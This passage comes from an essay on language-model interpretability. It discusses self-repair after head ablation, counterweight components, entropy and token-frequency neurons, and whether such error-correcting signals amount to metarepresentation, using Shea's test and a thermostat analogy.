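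In the other mechanism, later components oppose earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, which responds to that head, subtracts 0.7. If researchers remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. L10H7 similarly offsets part of the drop when researchers remove the heads that predict "Mary", because it then has less to suppress. Together with a similar head, it accounted for 39% of the self-repair on these sentences.

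Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but came to think that the repair might be a by-product. A consumer theory supports the second view. Training doesn't remove whole heads, so no mechanism persists because it compensated for a missing head.

More recent evidence suggests that much of the "repair" is present before anyone removes anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activity gradually from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the original verdict. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

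E(λ) = *a* + γλ,

where *a* and γ are constants for a given component and type of statement. A mechanism that detected damage should instead have stayed level until the signal was lost and then switched on.

In 52 of the 81 components, γ was reliably negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. If *a* is 0.2 and γ is −1, the component subtracts 0.8 from the normal verdict but adds 0.2 when the neurons carry no information about the verdict. The component follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes from its input.

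They used only statements that the models judged correctly, so the counterweights were opposing correct verdicts. Evidently the counterweights can be active without an error. Their activity could still help prevent overconfidence, as with L10H7, but showing this would require knowing what the counterweights do when the verdict is wrong, and whether opposing it helps.

The release of existing opposition may not explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from components outside the group that suppresses copying. The 0.51 is a net total across many components, so it could include contributions from other opposing components as well as genuine backups.

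Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more ambitious possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that many components use the residual stream as a guess at the final output and act to reduce its error. Their outputs would then resemble reward prediction errors, since adding 2 to the logit of "Denver" would be right only if the existing guess was 2 too low. The evidence is mixed. Some heads contribute less when researchers add a head's own output to its input, as if the task were already done. But the heads that continue repeated text don't seem to have backups, although the hypothesis predicts that they would.

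### Neurons that lower confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last layer that affect a model's confidence without much affecting which word it ranks highest. An entropy neuron writes a large vector in directions that the final matrix maps almost to zero, so the vector hardly changes any logit directly. But it makes the residual stream larger, so normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together, as in the third row of the table above.

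The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model became much more confident during the repeat. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average level from the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. After "Mes", for example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss.

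Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, though the model expresses no doubt in words. The neuron's consumer is the normalisation step, which rescales every logit. The neuron responds to repetition through the heads that continue repeated text, and its activity fell almost to its earlier level when the researchers disabled three of those heads. But repetition doesn't explain why lowering confidence helps. If the text repeated and the model's confidence was already right, lowering it would make the predictions worse. The neuron's output could therefore represent *these probabilities are too extreme*, which would also pass Shea's test. The signal from the earlier heads may only represent that the text is repeating.

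Token frequency neurons instead move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in text, which is a sensible default when the context provides little information about the next token. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The consumer is the step that converts logits to probabilities. A token's frequency determines how the neuron changes that token's logit, but the change helps only if the model was relying too little on the default, which can happen without any particular prediction being false.

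Later work supports this account of entropy neurons but suggests they matter less for abstention. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three of them from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Removing them from a version of the model without normalisation had no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons before and after tuning, and concludes that they can't explain how tuning changes a model's confidence. They are therefore unlikely to explain why a tuned model has learned to say "I don't know".

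*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly treats them as calibrating the output rather than computing the confidence a model reports. It also distinguishes two kinds of account. In the first, confidence is a readout of the signal that chose the answer. In the second, called "second-order", confidence uses a separate signal. A separate signal isn't enough for metarepresentation, because it could also be about the player.

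Entropy neurons may respond to more than repetition. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether they regulate copying from the prompt when the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. If they respond to the contradiction itself, they would be closer to the error signal we are looking for, which depends on a conflict between two things the model represents.

### Does a thermostat represent its own errors?

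Opposing an earlier state is probably not enough for metarepresentation, because transformer layers do it routinely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two contributions are equally large, the second cancels a fifth of the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened about 8 to 12 times per token. It seems implausible that the model represents itself as mistaken each time.

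The worry also applies outside neural networks. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and turns on the heating to reduce the difference. A dopamine signal that carries a reward prediction error also helps reduce a difference, so it may seem arbitrary to say that the dopamine signal is about a representation and the thermostat's signal is not.

Shea's test gives a principled reason for the distinction, at least for a simple thermostat. Suppose the target is fixed at 20 degrees and the sensor reads 18 when the room is at 20. The thermostat's signal calls for 2 degrees of heating, which will make the room too warm, so the signal is wrong, like the robot's distance signal. The thermostat corrects the room, which isn't a representation. A monkey's dopamine signal corrects the monkey's expectation, and this error signal can be correct even if the expectation is false.

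Other devices are harder to exclude. The designers of a thermostat with a dial meant it to bring the room to whatever temperature is set on the dial, so whether its signal is correct arguably depends partly on the dial's content. A thermometer that checks its reading against a more accurate one and adjusts itself is an even clearer case. Its error signal succeeds only if it matches the gap between the temperatures the two readings represent, so it seems to pass the test.

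We can accept this result because it implies little. The thermometer needs no concept of error for its signal to mean *the reading is too high*. Describing the signal that way explains why the adjustment improves later readings, while a description in terms of voltages, or of firing rates in a brain, explains this only if we add what they stand for. Some people will instead take the result as a reason to reject the test, or say that an error signal merely evaluates another state and represents nothing. Ramsey would probably reply that the signal is still only a relay.

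The test also requires us to know why a reversal is useful, which we don't yet know for adjacent layers. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they amplify one layer's contribution, the next layer opposes it more strongly. The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. At the end of "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". The removed candidates would be false, so removing them could be a metarepresentation. But Patrawala and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. A layer might also erase correct information that is no longer useful, to make room for new information.

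L10H7 is a better candidate because we know more about what it suppresses and when the suppression helps. But its output concerns only whether the earlier layers gave a particular word too high a probability. The head suppresses a word by attending to an earlier occurrence of it, so it can't single out "Chicago" as a wrong birthplace unless Chicago, or a closely related word, is already in the prompt. A model could contain many such heads and still have no state that represents its ignorance of where a player was born.
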